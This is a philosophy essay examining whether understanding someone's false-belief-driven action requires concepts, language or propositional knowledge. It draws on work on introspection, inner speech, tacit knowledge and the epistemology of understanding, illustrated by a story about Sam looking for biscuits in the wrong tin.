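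The onlooker may not have to meet the constraint in full. A person who could recombine attitudes and contents only when thinking about Sam might still understand Sam perfectly well. Kammerer and Frankish treat being conceptual as a matter of degree. They put beliefs that have discrete contents and recombinable parts, and that connect freely with the person's other beliefs, at one end, and sensations with none of these features at the other. A belief with recombinable parts that was cut off from the person's other reasoning would fall in between, so the requirement that understanding be conceptual has no sharp lower limit.

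### How else a mind could represent itself

Kammerer and Frankish mainly ask what introspection could be like in animals, machines or aliens. They imagine a simple mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection, and ask what an engineer could add. They define introspection as any process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states and can use those representations to control its behaviour at the time. They add that the states must in fact be mental, but the system need not represent them *as* mental.

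In one of their examples, people cannot detect their emotions directly. A mechanism in their brains monitors their behaviour and how others react. When it picks up signs of anger, such as a raised voice, rapid gestures and frightened faces, everything looks red to them. Sadness makes everything look blue. Such a person could learn to leave the room when everything turned red without thinking of redness as a sign of anything in her mind.

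They also describe creatures whose concepts of their own states are very different from ours. A "neuralist" introspects its dopamine levels and firing rates. A "controller" introspects only what it can do. A human might notice that she believes her card's PIN is 3336, whereas a controller would notice that it can pay for things and withdraw money. If Sam were a controller, he would come back to the kitchen and notice no belief about tins, only a supposed ability to get a biscuit by opening the red one.

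Kammerer and Frankish discuss an argument, taken from Kant, that closely resembles the conceptual constraint. It holds that a system has genuine mental states only if it can judge "These are my thoughts", which requires concepts of the self and of thought. Kammerer and Frankish are willing to let their opponents reserve the word "mental" for systems with these concepts. They would then study states that work like mental states in systems without them, and they think the project would be almost as interesting.

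This is a reasonable defence of a research project, but it works less well against the conceptual constraint, which is about what a creature grasps, not which of its states should be called mental. The neuralist knows about its own representations the way someone who weighs a photograph knows about the photograph. It may use that knowledge to control itself very well and still not know that any of its states are about biscuits.

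In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar objects that the definition is too liberal to pick out anything worth studying. He invents "bistrospection", in which a system represents local restaurants in a way it can use to control its behaviour, whether or not it represents them as restaurants. Aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel cache are bistrospecting. So is a person looking up nearby restaurants on a phone. Stoljar argues that the two cases have too little in common to be a subject for research. The aliens also illustrate how little a creature may understand about something it represents, since they know nothing about restaurants.

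Stoljar proposes restricting introspection to conscious states, and to processes different from the ones we use to find out about other people, but he doesn't require a system to represent its states as mental. On his definition, a person who inferred her anger from how others reacted would not be introspecting, but a creature with a special process for detecting its own conscious states would be, even if it lacked the concept of representation. So both Stoljar and the account he criticises leave room for introspection without metarepresentation.

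It may be hard to tell which of the two a system is doing. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, considers a model by the philosopher Jorge Morales that treats introspection as signal detection. An experience produces an internal response whose strength varies with noise, and the person classifies the response by comparing its strength with a threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, she would classify a response of 7 as pain and a response of 3 as no pain. The first output looks like a judgement that she is in pain, but the process might only sort responses into two types, without characterising either as pain or as a mental state. The formal model fits both descriptions, and Dołęga leaves the question open.

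### How much of the concept is enough

The argument for the constraint also includes the claim that understanding a representational fact takes "the concept of representing". This requirement could be strong or weak, but it shouldn't be so strong that the onlooker needs a theory of representation. She needs some concept that picks out Sam's representing, but she doesn't need the word for it or a view about what frogs represent.

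Perhaps the onlooker could manage with only part of the concept of representation. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that chimpanzees may represent others as seeing or knowing about things that are really there, but not as having false beliefs, though they mention newer evidence that chimpanzees can represent false beliefs in certain settings. If chimpanzees applied the simpler concepts to themselves, they would represent their mental states as relations to things but not as having contents. An onlooker with only these concepts could think that Sam knows where the biscuits are and, after they are moved, that he no longer knows. But if Sam doesn't know, he might just as well search every tin, so she would have no reason to expect him to go to the red one.

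A pair of artificial neural networks built by Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, and described by Dołęga, seems to have a different part of the concept. One network learns to detect a stimulus. The other compares the first network's inputs with its outputs and places a high or low bet on whether it got the answer right. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans describe the system as knowing that it knows. The bet tracks something close to the distinction between being right and being wrong, which the onlooker who has only the concept of knowing cannot apply to Sam's belief. But the bet is only high or low, and does not specify what the first network took to be there. If the onlooker could do only this with Sam, she would expect him to be wrong without knowing which tin he would open.

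To understand his reach, she has to combine the two and think of him as taking the biscuits to be in a particular place where they might not be. She could do this with an everyday thought such as "he's going by where they used to be". If she can also think this way about other people and other mistakes, we have good reason to credit her with the concept of believing, even if she has never reflected on it.

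It would be a mistake to relax the requirement further by counting the concept as "implicit" in anyone whose thoughts carry information about her own mind. Suzy's answer that Daddy is home carries the information that she believes it, and any adult who hears her can learn this. But if Dretske is right about her, Suzy cannot consider the possibility that she thinks Daddy is home when he is out.

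## Whether one must be able to put it into words

An onlooker can have the concept of belief, and use it to think about what Sam would do if he had seen the biscuits move, without being able to say what she is thinking. Under the verbal demand, she does not fully understand him. The strong version requires her to form the sentence "Sam believes that the biscuits are in the red tin", at least silently. The weaker version requires only that she have a language, whether or not she uses it on this occasion. The man who lost his speech after a stroke fails the strong version if he has lost inner speech too, but he may pass the weaker one.

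### Bermúdez's argument

In his 2003 book *Thinking without Words*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that some thinking is impossible without language. He credits animals and infants with real thoughts about the world. What he thinks they can't do is think about thoughts, which he calls *intentional ascent*, because this requires *semantic ascent*, or thinking about words. He has restated the argument several times, and Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*, set out a 2018 version in nine steps. For beliefs, it comes to this:

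1. To attribute a belief to someone is to think about a thought, namely the one he believes.
2. People do this consciously, so they must hold the thought in mind by means of a vehicle they are conscious of.
3. The vehicle must show how the thought is built up from its parts.
4. Sentences show this, and images and maps do not.
5. Nobody is conscious of sentences in an inner language of thought, so the sentences must belong to a natural language such as English.
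6. So attributing a belief requires a natural language.

The third step is the hardest to follow, and Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, explains it with the thought that a church is to the left of a Chinese restaurant. Someone who attributes this thought is crediting the thinker with several abilities that he could recombine in other thoughts, as the generality constraint requires. She is not picturing the view from the street. An English sentence has different words for these abilities, whereas a picture of the street does not separate them.

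The onlooker needs this structure to work out what Sam will infer. If Sam also believes that Ann has taken the red tin to work, he will conclude that the biscuits are there. Bermúdez thinks a person could not check this inference using maps alone. That would require treating each map as expressing a proposition, and he thinks we only understand how to do that by putting the propositions into sentences.

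Sentences are probably not the only way to follow a piece of reasoning. Bernués and Jorba suggest that someone could picture Jan, Júlia and Mia to check that if Jan is taller than Júlia, and Júlia is taller than Mia, then Jan is taller than Mia. Similarly, the onlooker could imagine Ann carrying off the red tin with the biscuits inside. Bermúdez could answer that the onlooker still has to take this as what *Sam* would conclude, and a picture of the tin doesn't show whose conclusion it is. But that is a reason for requiring the concept of belief, and requiring English would need a further argument.

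Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, objects to Bermúdez's argument by elimination that we need sentences to think about thoughts. Bermúdez admits that we have little idea what the vehicles of nonlinguistic thought are, so he can hardly have ruled them out. Butterfill adds that arguing by elimination doesn't explain why the sentences we use to communicate should be linked to the thoughts we can think about.

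### Lurz's reply

Robert Lurz denies the second step in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (2007). He argues that Bermúdez relies on the implausible empirical assumption that people attribute beliefs consciously. The onlooker may expect Sam to go to the red tin, and realise only when asked that she was relying on what he believes. If attributions can be unconscious, their vehicles can be too, and an inner language of thought would be enough.

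Lurz also thinks Bermúdez may be confusing a thought with its vehicle, or with whatever a person uses to keep the thought in mind. If the onlooker thinks consciously about Sam's belief, she is conscious of what he believes, but not necessarily of the vehicle. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2010), in *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, quote Lurz as saying it would be coherent for the vehicle to be an unconscious sentence while she attends to something more like an image. So the man who had the stroke might picture biscuits in the red tin while an unconscious representation supplied the structure that the picture lacks.

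Bermúdez's 2026 paper answers a similar objection by limiting his claim. He says he was only ever trying to explain conscious thinking about thoughts, and that unconscious intentional ascent, if it exists, is a separate subject. This protects his argument from Lurz's first objection but makes it less relevant to the onlooker. She would need language to reflect on Sam's belief, for instance to ask whether he had good evidence for it, but she might understand his reach without such reflection.

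According to DeChant's *Mindreading, Language and Simulation* (2010), Bermúdez argues that attributions must at least be accessible to consciousness, because people use them to make practical decisions and make those decisions consciously. DeChant replies that Bermúdez uses "consciously accessible" in two senses. If the phrase means only that an attribution can play a part in decisions, the argument does not show that people must be able to put attributions into words. If it means something stronger, Bermúdez has not shown that attributions must be accessible in that way.

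Experiments have tested whether people need inner speech to attribute beliefs. Bernués and Jorba describe one in which Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus showed silent cartoons to adults aged 19 to 31 and asked them to pick the more plausible of two endings. Participants also had to repeat words they heard through headphones, which should have kept them from silently composing sentences. They performed worse overall, but not particularly at attributing beliefs. Dungan and Saxe ran a similar study using films of actors dressed as animals, in which a cat moves a rabbit's carrots. Repeating words made people perform worse, but so did repeating rhythms, so the effect was not specific to words.

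These results are good evidence against the strong version of the verbal demand. They aren't evidence against the weaker version, since every participant had learned a language years earlier and might have needed it to acquire the concept of belief. Bermúdez also suspects that many such experiments test a more primitive skill, such as keeping track of what others have perceived. He thinks people attribute beliefs much less often than most psychologists suppose.

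Some people report having no inner speech, a condition that Nedergaard and Lupyan call anendophasia. They are worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but Bernués and Jorba see no sign that they are unable to attribute beliefs. People who do have inner speech often think in fragments. The onlooker's inner speech might be only "the red one!", which doesn't show the structure of Sam's thought. Bermúdez replies that unconscious processes have already settled what such a fragment means by the time she hears it in her head. But if so, they might also settle the meaning of an image before she is aware of it. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente compare inner speech to a chairperson telling a speaker "no time", but pointing at a watch would have worked just as well.

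### Davidson on belief and language

If Donald Davidson's argument is right, the weaker version of the verbal demand is trivially true. He held that a creature without a language has no beliefs, so any onlooker who has a belief about Sam must have a language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports his reasoning that having a belief requires the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language.

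Davidson supports the first step with an argument from surprise. Suppose Sam opens the red tin and is surprised to find it empty. Davidson thinks Sam must believe that his earlier belief was false, which requires the concepts of belief and falsity. He also thinks that anyone who believes something must be capable of surprise on finding it false. For the second step, he argues that a creature can grasp that beliefs may be false only if it has the idea of an objective world for them to be false about. He thinks it can get that idea only by comparing its beliefs with other people's, and that this takes language.

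If the first step is right, three-year-old Suzy doesn't believe that Daddy is home, because she has no developed concept of belief. This is hard to accept, because she can tell us that he is home and will run to the door to look for him.

Peter Carruthers's account of surprise avoids this result. On his view, Sam needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents, that there are biscuits in the tin and that there are none. When it detects one, it makes him more alert, widens his eyes and turns his attention to the tin. Neither content is about a belief. Davidson could insist that real surprise also requires Sam to think "I was wrong". But then he would need a new reason to say that every believer is capable of real surprise, because the mechanism Carruthers describes seems to be enough for a creature to correct its mistakes.

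### Three meanings of "propositional"

Part of the appeal of the verbal demand comes from the word "propositional", which philosophers use in at least three ways when they discuss whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so:

- On the *format* reading, a mental state is propositional if its vehicle has a structure like a sentence's.
- On the *availability* reading, it is propositional if the person can bring its content to mind and express it in words.
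- On the *attribution* reading, it is propositional if other people can correctly report it using a that-clause, or a phrase such as "knows where" that is equivalent to one.

Only the availability reading requires the onlooker to be able to put her state into words. A state with a sentence-like vehicle may be unconscious, and she may not know how to translate it into English. The attribution reading requires words only from whoever is reporting the state. We can say that the man who had the stroke knows where Sam will look, even if he can't say so himself.

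If Sam uses something like a map, his state is propositional on the attribution reading but not on the format reading. The philosopher Jason Stanley uses the attribution reading to argue that even a cyclist's skill is propositional. Few cyclists could describe the way they ride, but his reason is that a cyclist knows, of a certain way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride.

The propositional demand is therefore much weaker than the verbal one. Even if understanding must be propositional in the attribution sense, it doesn't follow that the onlooker must be able to state what she understands, because that conclusion relies on a different sense of "propositional".

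### Knowledge that nobody can state

Grammar is the standard example of knowledge that people use without being able to state it. Longworth (2009), in *A Plea for Understanding*, discusses the sentence "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat." Most people find it baffling at first, but with a little thought they realise it means he is too intelligent for anyone to expect us to beat *him*. They have used a rule of English to work out who would be beaten, yet hardly any of them could state the rule. Many linguists would say they know it *tacitly*.

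Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that such states are not beliefs. He called them *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief, and said they differ from beliefs in two ways. People can usually become conscious of their beliefs but not of these states. Beliefs also combine freely with one another to produce new beliefs, and subdoxastic states don't. Suppose a speaker's mind stores a rule of grammar, and a linguist convinces her that if this is a rule of English, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she believed the rule, she could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But having it stored in her language system doesn't help her draw this conclusion.

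Gareth Evans used a tiny language to answer the worry that, if tacit knowledge is unconscious and isolated, we can attribute to a speaker any rule that fits what she says. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One theory of the language lists what each sentence means, using 100 separate rules. Another has a rule for each name, a rule for each predicate and one for combining them, which makes 21. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so both fit a speaker who understands all 100 sentences.

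Evans thought there could still be a fact about which theory she tacitly knows, because that depends on what explains her understanding. If she knows the 21 rules, a single state helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. How she learns and forgets could provide evidence of this. After she learns a new name from one or two sentences, she should understand it with the other predicates without being taught. If an injury destroys her understanding of the name, she should stop understanding all ten sentences at once. A speaker who had only the list could lose one sentence and keep the other 99. Martin Davies developed this into a general condition that to tacitly know a theory that uses one rule to derive several facts about meaning, a speaker must have one underlying state that causally explains the matching abilities.

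The onlooker may know the rule connecting belief and desire in this way. She expects Sam to do what would get him a biscuit if his beliefs were true, and she expects the same kind of thing of Ann and everyone else. Some common state in her probably produces all these expectations. Her understanding of Sam is no worse if she cannot state the rule, just as she can understand English without being a linguist.

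But her grasp of what Sam believes can't be isolated in the way Stich describes. If it were, she couldn't use it to warn him, play a trick on him or explain to herself why he looks confused when he opens the tin. So she doesn't need to put the thought into words, but she must be able to combine it with her other thoughts.

### Patient DF

The case of DF, a patient with brain damage, shows how precise an isolated state can be. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues asked her to post a card through a slot set at different angles. DF could not report the slot's angle, but when she reached out to post the card, she turned it to match the slot. Damage to one visual pathway had left her unable to recognise the orientation of objects, but another pathway, which guides movement, still worked.

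DF's performance shows that a person's behaviour can depend on detailed information that she can't report. Philosophers disagree about whether she has propositional knowledge of how to post the card. Stanley says she does, though part of this knowledge rests on a nonconceptual grasp of the slot's orientation. Others deny it because she can't say which way the slot is facing. They may be using "propositional" in different senses, since on the attribution reading her inability to say this doesn't settle whether she has propositional knowledge.

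The case is weaker evidence that someone could understand Sam's belief without words. DF still had her language, and she also did badly when the researchers asked her to show them the slot's angle by turning the card in her hand, without posting it. She could use the information for little except moving her hand, so her problem wasn't a lack of words for something she had grasped. An onlooker in the same position might find her hand drifting towards the red tin as Sam came in, but be unable to point to it when asked where he would look. It would be strange to credit her with understanding his choice.

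### Understanding a word without knowing what it means

The philosopher Dean Pettit argues that understanding a language requires no propositional knowledge, even tacit, of what its words mean. On his view, someone could understand "biscuit" without knowing that it means biscuit. Words are representations too, so if he is right, people can understand at least one kind of representation without knowing the facts about what it represents.

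Pettit argues that understanding can survive in conditions where knowledge does not. Suppose Ann is on a train in Germany and asks another passenger what "Keks" means. He speaks no German but guesses "biscuit", which happens to be right. Ann has no reason to doubt him. Her belief is true only by luck, as in a Gettier case, so she doesn't know what the word means. Yet when someone offers her a Keks, she seems to understand the word perfectly well. Pettit also argues that understanding doesn't even require belief. If Ann found out that the man was guessing, she might stop believing that the word means biscuit but still hear it that way when the next person said it.

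One objection to Pettit's view is that it can't explain how people choose their words. If Ann wants a biscuit and asks for a Keks, she presumably uses that word because she takes it to mean biscuit. Without such a belief, it would be hard to see her request as something she did for a reason. This objection works better against what Pettit says about belief than against what he says about knowledge, because a belief that is true only by luck can still be a good reason for choosing a word.

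However, the objection gives little support to the demand that one be able to put what a process represents into words. People can take a word to mean something without being able to explain what it means. Most English speakers, for example, use "although" correctly every day without being able to define it.

Longworth argues that knowing what a speaker said isn't enough for understanding the utterance either, because there are other ways to know what was said. A German speaker might tell Ann that Sam thinks the biscuits are in the red tin, and a friend might translate. Ann would then know what the speaker said, and could even repeat the German sentence, without having understood it.

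### Having nothing to state

The neighbour who dropped in late can't tell us what Sam believes about the biscuits because, although she has the words, she has no particular content in mind. The man who had the stroke can't tell us either, but he may have a content in mind that he is unable to express.

We can tell them apart by changing the story and asking them to point to the tin Sam will open:

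- While Sam is out, someone moves the biscuits from the red tin to the blue one. He will open the red tin.
- Sam watches the same move through the window. He will open the blue tin.
- Sam sees the biscuits in the blue tin, and someone moves them to the red one after he leaves. He will open the blue tin.
- Sam sees the biscuits in the red tin, where they stay, but a friend convinces him that they are now in the blue one. He will open the blue tin.

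If the man watches all four scenes and points to the right tin each time, he is probably not guessing, because someone choosing between two tins at random would get all four right only one time in 16. He also can't be pointing to where the biscuits are, or to where Sam last saw them, since both rules give the wrong answer in the last scene. If the neighbour comes in after each scene has finished, she can only guess.

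This still leaves some doubt about exactly what the man has grasped. He may think that Sam believes the biscuits are in the red tin, or that Sam believes they are in the tin by the kettle, which is the same tin. Davidson raised this problem for animals. A dog barking up a tree may believe that the cat is up there, or only that a small furry object is, and Davidson thought that behaviour other than speech could never justify such fine distinctions.

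His critics reply that suitable experiments can justify at least some of them. After someone swaps the two tins while Sam is out, the man will point to the red tin if he thinks Sam goes by colour, and to the one by the kettle if he thinks Sam goes by position. It is much harder to think of a test, other than asking the man, that would show whether he takes Sam to think of the tin as "my grandmother's tin" or as "the tin that belonged to my mother's mother". With distinctions this fine, we may not be able to tell whether the man has grasped one of the two contents but can't state it, or hasn't settled on either.

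## Whether understanding is more than knowing propositions

Ann was at work when Sam opened the red tin. If a friend tells her he opened it because he thought the biscuits were inside, she can meet all three demands: she has a whole proposition, she thinks of it as something Sam believed, and she can put it into words. But many epistemologists hold that someone could know such a proposition and still not understand why the event happened.

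### Three kinds of understanding

As Gordon explains in *Is There Propositional Understanding?* (2012), epistemologists usually distinguish three kinds of understanding. Ann can understand *that* the biscuits have moved. She can understand *why* Sam opened the red tin. And she can understand a *subject matter*, such as cookery, or Sam himself.

Gordon denies that there is a separate state of understanding that something is so. Often "understand" just means "know". A traveller who says she understands that the airline has cancelled her flight means she knows it, and she would probably say so if another passenger asked whether she had some further insight. At other times the word signals doubt, as when someone who hasn't checked the timetable says, "I understand that the train leaves at seven." It can also soften a complaint. A woman whose partner comes home very late might say, "I understand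 that we have an agreement", though she remembers the agreement perfectly well.

Some cases of understanding seem to involve more than knowledge. An expert in laboratory work understands that he must be careful around certain chemicals. But Gordon thinks that if we asked the expert what he understands, he would tell us why the chemicals are dangerous, or something about chemistry, and not just repeat that he must be careful. Jonathan Kvanvig suggests that understanding a fact requires grasping how it fits with other facts in a subject. Gordon replies that what the person understands is then no longer a single proposition.

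Her argument relies heavily on how people would rephrase what they say, and people can be in states they have no good words for. But the argument fits Sam's case well. If Ann says she understands that he thought the biscuits were in the red tin, she may mean only that she knows he thought so. If she means more, she probably means that she understands why he thought so, or why he opened that tin. It is harder to say whether understanding why he opened it is just knowing more propositions.

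### Knowing a cause without understanding

*Understanding: not know-how* (Sullivan 2018) adapts an example from Duncan Pritchard. A man's house burns down, and the fire marshal tells him that some old 9-volt batteries sparked and set fire to their box. The man remembers touching such a battery with his tongue as a child and feeling a jolt. He sees how the fire started and how he could have prevented it. He tells his young daughter only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She believes him, so she knows the cause. But she has no idea how a battery could start a fire, and the other batteries around the house have never started one. Most epistemologists in this debate say that she doesn't understand why the house burned down.

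This difference is hard to see in Sam's case, because Ann already knows how beliefs and desires lead people to act. Once she hears what he thought, she can work out the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar example from Stephen Grimm, in which someone explains why he is late for a meeting by saying "traffic", and his listener understands at once. The daughter lacks the background knowledge to make the same use of "batteries".

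Alison Hills describes what the daughter lacks as a set of abilities. On her account, someone who understands why *p*, where the reason is *q*, believes that *q* is why *p* and can do six things in the right circumstances. If *p* is that Sam opens the red tin, and *q* is that he thinks the biscuits are in it, she can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why he opens the red tin;
2. explain it in her own words;
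3. conclude that he will open the red tin, given that he thinks the biscuits are in it;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as that Ann will look in the cupboard, given that she thinks the tea is there;
5. give the right explanation when she learns that he opened the red tin;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case, when she learns that Ann looked in the cupboard.

Hills calls this set of abilities "cognitive control". In her example, someone without it has read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat. This person may know all three propositions and still be unable to make the connection herself.

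### Maps, models and the orrery

Other accounts replace Hills's list with an inner representation that the person who understands can work with. Grimm compares it to a "mobile" map, which shows how some things depend on others and changes as they change. A map for Sam would link what he saw, what people told him, where he thinks the biscuits are, how hungry he is and which tin he opens. An onlooker with this map in mind expects that if Sam had seen the biscuits being moved, his belief and his choice would have been different, but he would have been just as hungry.

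On Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account, understanding something consists entirely in being able to work with a mental representation of it. A person understands a thing if she could make small changes to her representation of it that would let her draw useful conclusions about the thing or act on it effectively. The context determines how useful the conclusions have to be.

Linda Zagzebski argues that what we understand has a nonpropositional structure, and that we may represent it with maps, graphs or three-dimensional models instead of a series of propositions. She may well be right about the representations, but on the possible-worlds view, the content of a map is also a proposition. So an onlooker might understand Sam using a mental map, without any sentence-like thoughts about him, and still know something propositional.

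Peter Lipton's example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, raises the same problem. Roughly every 26 months, Mars appears to stop, drift backwards against the stars for about ten weeks and then move forwards again. Astronomers call this retrograde motion. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery can watch the model Earth, on its faster inner track, catch up with Mars and pass it. As it passes, the line of sight from Earth to Mars swings backwards, much as a slower car seems to slip backwards when you overtake it. In his 2009 essay *Understanding without Explanation*, Lipton says that a person could come to understand retrograde motion this way and be unable to formulate an explanation of it.

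This is a good argument against the verbal demand. It is weaker as an argument that understanding doesn't require an explanation, because she may have an explanation that she can't put into words. It also doesn't show that she has learned no proposition, because on the attribution reading she may now know that Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

### Whether more knowledge would be enough

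Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argues that, at least in science, to understand why something occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it. This leaves open whether grasping an explanation is more than knowing it. Reductionists say it isn't. On their view, to understand why Sam opened the red tin is to know that he opened it because he thought the biscuits were in it. Grimm takes a middle position, on which understanding is knowledge of causes, but its object is the way one thing depends on another, not a proposition describing that dependence.

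Reductionists such as Paulina Sliwa say that the father understands the fire better than his daughter because he knows more about why the house burned down. Amber Riaz, writing about moral understanding, describes full understanding as a kind of "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why things are so in slightly different cases and why the differences matter. In Sam's case, this would include knowing that he would have opened the blue tin if he had seen the biscuits move.

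The list of cases could become very long. If ten features of Sam's situation could each be one of two ways, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to know about. The reductionist can shorten the list with a general proposition, such as Fodor's rule that people try to do what they think will get them what they want. But the onlooker then has to apply the rule, and Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why another proposition may not help with this. In his story, a tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers him, including the premise that the conclusion follows from the others, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. An onlooker who reasoned like the tortoise could know Fodor's rule and what Sam wanted and believed, without expecting him to open the red tin.

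Carroll's story is not a decisive objection to reduction, because people need some ability to reason in order to know almost anything. Sullivan bases her reply to Hills on a similar point, contrasting two kinds of ability. A potter can centre clay on a wheel, and watching videos doesn't guarantee that anyone else could do it. A good detective can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and this ability gives him knowledge of ordinary propositions. Sullivan argues that all six of Hills's abilities are like the detective's. Explaining in one's own words why the house burned down, for example, is not so different from answering whether batteries caused the fire, which the daughter can do. Some of Hills's abilities involve similar cases, but so does ordinary knowledge. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would still have got the colour right had things been slightly different.

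If Sullivan is right, the abilities that make up understanding give us no reason to class it as know-how. She leaves open whether what we grasp is a proposition, and she doesn't claim to have shown that understanding is propositional knowledge.

Morita (2024) replies in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* that Sullivan confuses the abilities a person uses to get knowledge with the abilities she gains by understanding. Suppose Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar (its electric charge is unevenly distributed) because it is shaped like a pyramid. She has good reason to trust the book, so she knows that its shape is the cause. But when she reads that the water molecule is bent, she may not realize that it is polar too. Her ability to pick out a reliable textbook gave her the knowledge about ammonia, but it doesn't enable her to work out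 that water is polar.

This seems right as an objection to Sullivan's argument about similar cases. The daughter may be very good at judging when her father is reliable, but that skill won't help her work out whether AA batteries would have started the fire. Xingming Hu has a better argument for the reductionists, which Morita also discusses. In Hu's example, a child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no answer when someone asks what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu says she doesn't know that her push made it move. If so, knowing a cause already requires being able to answer a few what-if questions. Morita thinks that these answers come from a prior understanding of what a cause is, and that answering many other what-if questions requires more.

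<br>

Hu accepts that knowing the cause isn't enough for a sophisticated understanding, so his view is closer to Morita's than their conclusions suggest. They agree that someone who knows a cause can answer some what-if questions but may be unable to answer others. They disagree about whether a person who can answer only the easy ones understands a little.

Pritchard and Hills also argue against reduction, much as Pettit did about "Keks", because they think understanding is compatible with a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. Suppose Ann asks a friend why Sam opened the red tin, and happens to pick the only one who tells her the truth. Her four other friends would have told her, falsely, that he opened it because red is his favourite colour. On their view, Ann doesn't know why Sam opened the tin, because she could easily have believed something false, but she can still understand why.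 However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that studies of people's judgements give only mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck, so the argument rests on an intuition that not everyone shares.

### What grasping might add

Bourget, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, tries to say what grasping is. He imagines Annie, a kind woman who loves animals. She knows that the animals people eat generally have short, miserable lives, and she can describe how slaughterhouses kill them, but she regularly buys meat. One day she visits a slaughterhouse and sees cows suffering and dying. She learns no new general facts, but she can no longer ignore the ones she knew, and she decides to become a vegetarian. Bourget says she has grasped those facts for the first time.

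In another of his examples, a twelve-year-old called Tara reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes it and is good enough at mathematics to reason about it, but she appreciates how big the difference is only when she sees a picture of the two drawn to scale.

Bourget explains grasping a proposition as having it as the content of a conscious experience. He doesn't mean a feeling of "aha!", which people can have when they have grasped nothing. Tara can't experience the sun and the earth themselves in this way, but she can experience one thing being far bigger than another, so she partly grasps the proposition.

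Tara's example supports this explanation better than Annie's. Tara could already draw the right conclusions about the sun, so what she gains seems to be an experience. Annie's reasoning changes as well. An inferentialist, who thinks that grasping a proposition is being able to reason well with it, can say that Annie didn't fully grasp what she knew because she never used it in deciding what to eat. One could also argue that she had always understood what happens in slaughterhouses and that the visit only made her care more.

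McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees with Bourget that grasping involves experience, but thinks the person must also match the experience to her thought. McSweeney imagines someone who has learned from books without pictures how two species of agave differ. She can state that one has wider, stouter leaves than the other, but with both plants in front of her she can't tell which is which. She has the right proposition and an experience of the plants, but doesn't connect them. Unlike Gordon, McSweeney treats understanding that something is so as a real state, and she identifies it with this kind of grasping.

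On McSweeney's account, Ann might grasp what Sam believed by imagining the kitchen as he left it and recognising that he thought it was still like that. This would probably make his mistake more vivid to her, but she probably does not need to imagine anything. If she can work out what he would have done in other circumstances, and explain why, she seems to understand his choice even if she has never pictured the kitchen.

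### Predicting Sam without explaining him

Rosa watches the four scenes from the earlier test, in which Sam sees the biscuits move, doesn't see them move, or hears from a friend where they are. She points to the right tin every time. When we ask how she knew, she says, "I just did," although, unlike the man who had the stroke, she can speak well.

Rosa understands on Wilkenfeld's account, provided that her predictions come from a representation of Sam that she can adjust and the context requires only predictions. Lipton's reasoning about the orrery also implies that she could understand without being able to explain. She does not understand on Hills's account, because although she can draw the right conclusions, she can't explain Sam's choice in her own words or give the right explanation when she learns what he did. Hills's list might need some loosening, since Sullivan accepts the objection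 that someone could understand without any linguistic abilities. But Rosa has those abilities and still can't explain the choice.

For a reductionist, whether Rosa understands depends on whether she knows that Sam chose the red tin because he thought the biscuits were there. She may know this even if she doesn't say it, because people can know things they can't state. On Strevens's account, it depends on whether she grasps a correct explanation. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, requires her to represent a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions in a range of conditions. For instance, if Rosa wanted to keep Sam away from the biscuits, she would have to see that she could leave them where they were and let him go on thinking they were somewhere else. Bourget and McSweeney would want to know what she experiences, which we can't learn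 from her predictions.

On most of these accounts, therefore, whether Rosa understands depends on how she makes her predictions. She might be following the rule that Sam opens whichever tin he last saw or heard had biscuits in it. This rule gives the right answer in all four scenes, so we could add a fifth, in which Sam sees the biscuits in the red tin and then a friend who is always playing tricks tells him they are in the blue one. Sam doesn't believe him and opens the red tin. If Rosa points to the blue tin, she was following the rule. If she points to the red one, she is probably responding to what Sam thinks, though she could have a more complicated rule that allows for friends who play tricks.

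Bengson's *The Unity of Understanding* (2017) similarly distinguishes skill from a mere knack. A person with a knack may do exactly what an expert does, but only the expert is guided by her grasp of the activity. The difference is likely to appear when conditions change, because a novice's grasp quickly proves inadequate.

### Degrees of understanding

Rosa's grasp might fail after four scenes or after forty, which suggests that she can understand Sam more or less well. Bengson counts this as a basic feature of understanding. He adds that understanding can be better or worse in several respects, including how orderly, coherent, robust and objective it is. This makes it difficult to rank people. Suppose Rosa makes the right prediction in ten new scenes out of ten but can explain none of them, while Ann gets seven right and explains all seven well. We can't say who understands Sam better overall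 until we decide how much prediction and explanation each count.

Bourget measures how complete a grasp is by how many parts of a proposition someone experiences, and how closely. But he says that whether a grasp is good depends on its purpose, and a less complete one can be better for that purpose. A correct prediction is enough if Rosa only wants to put the biscuits where Sam will look, but she needs to know what misled him if she wants to stop him making the same mistake tomorrow.

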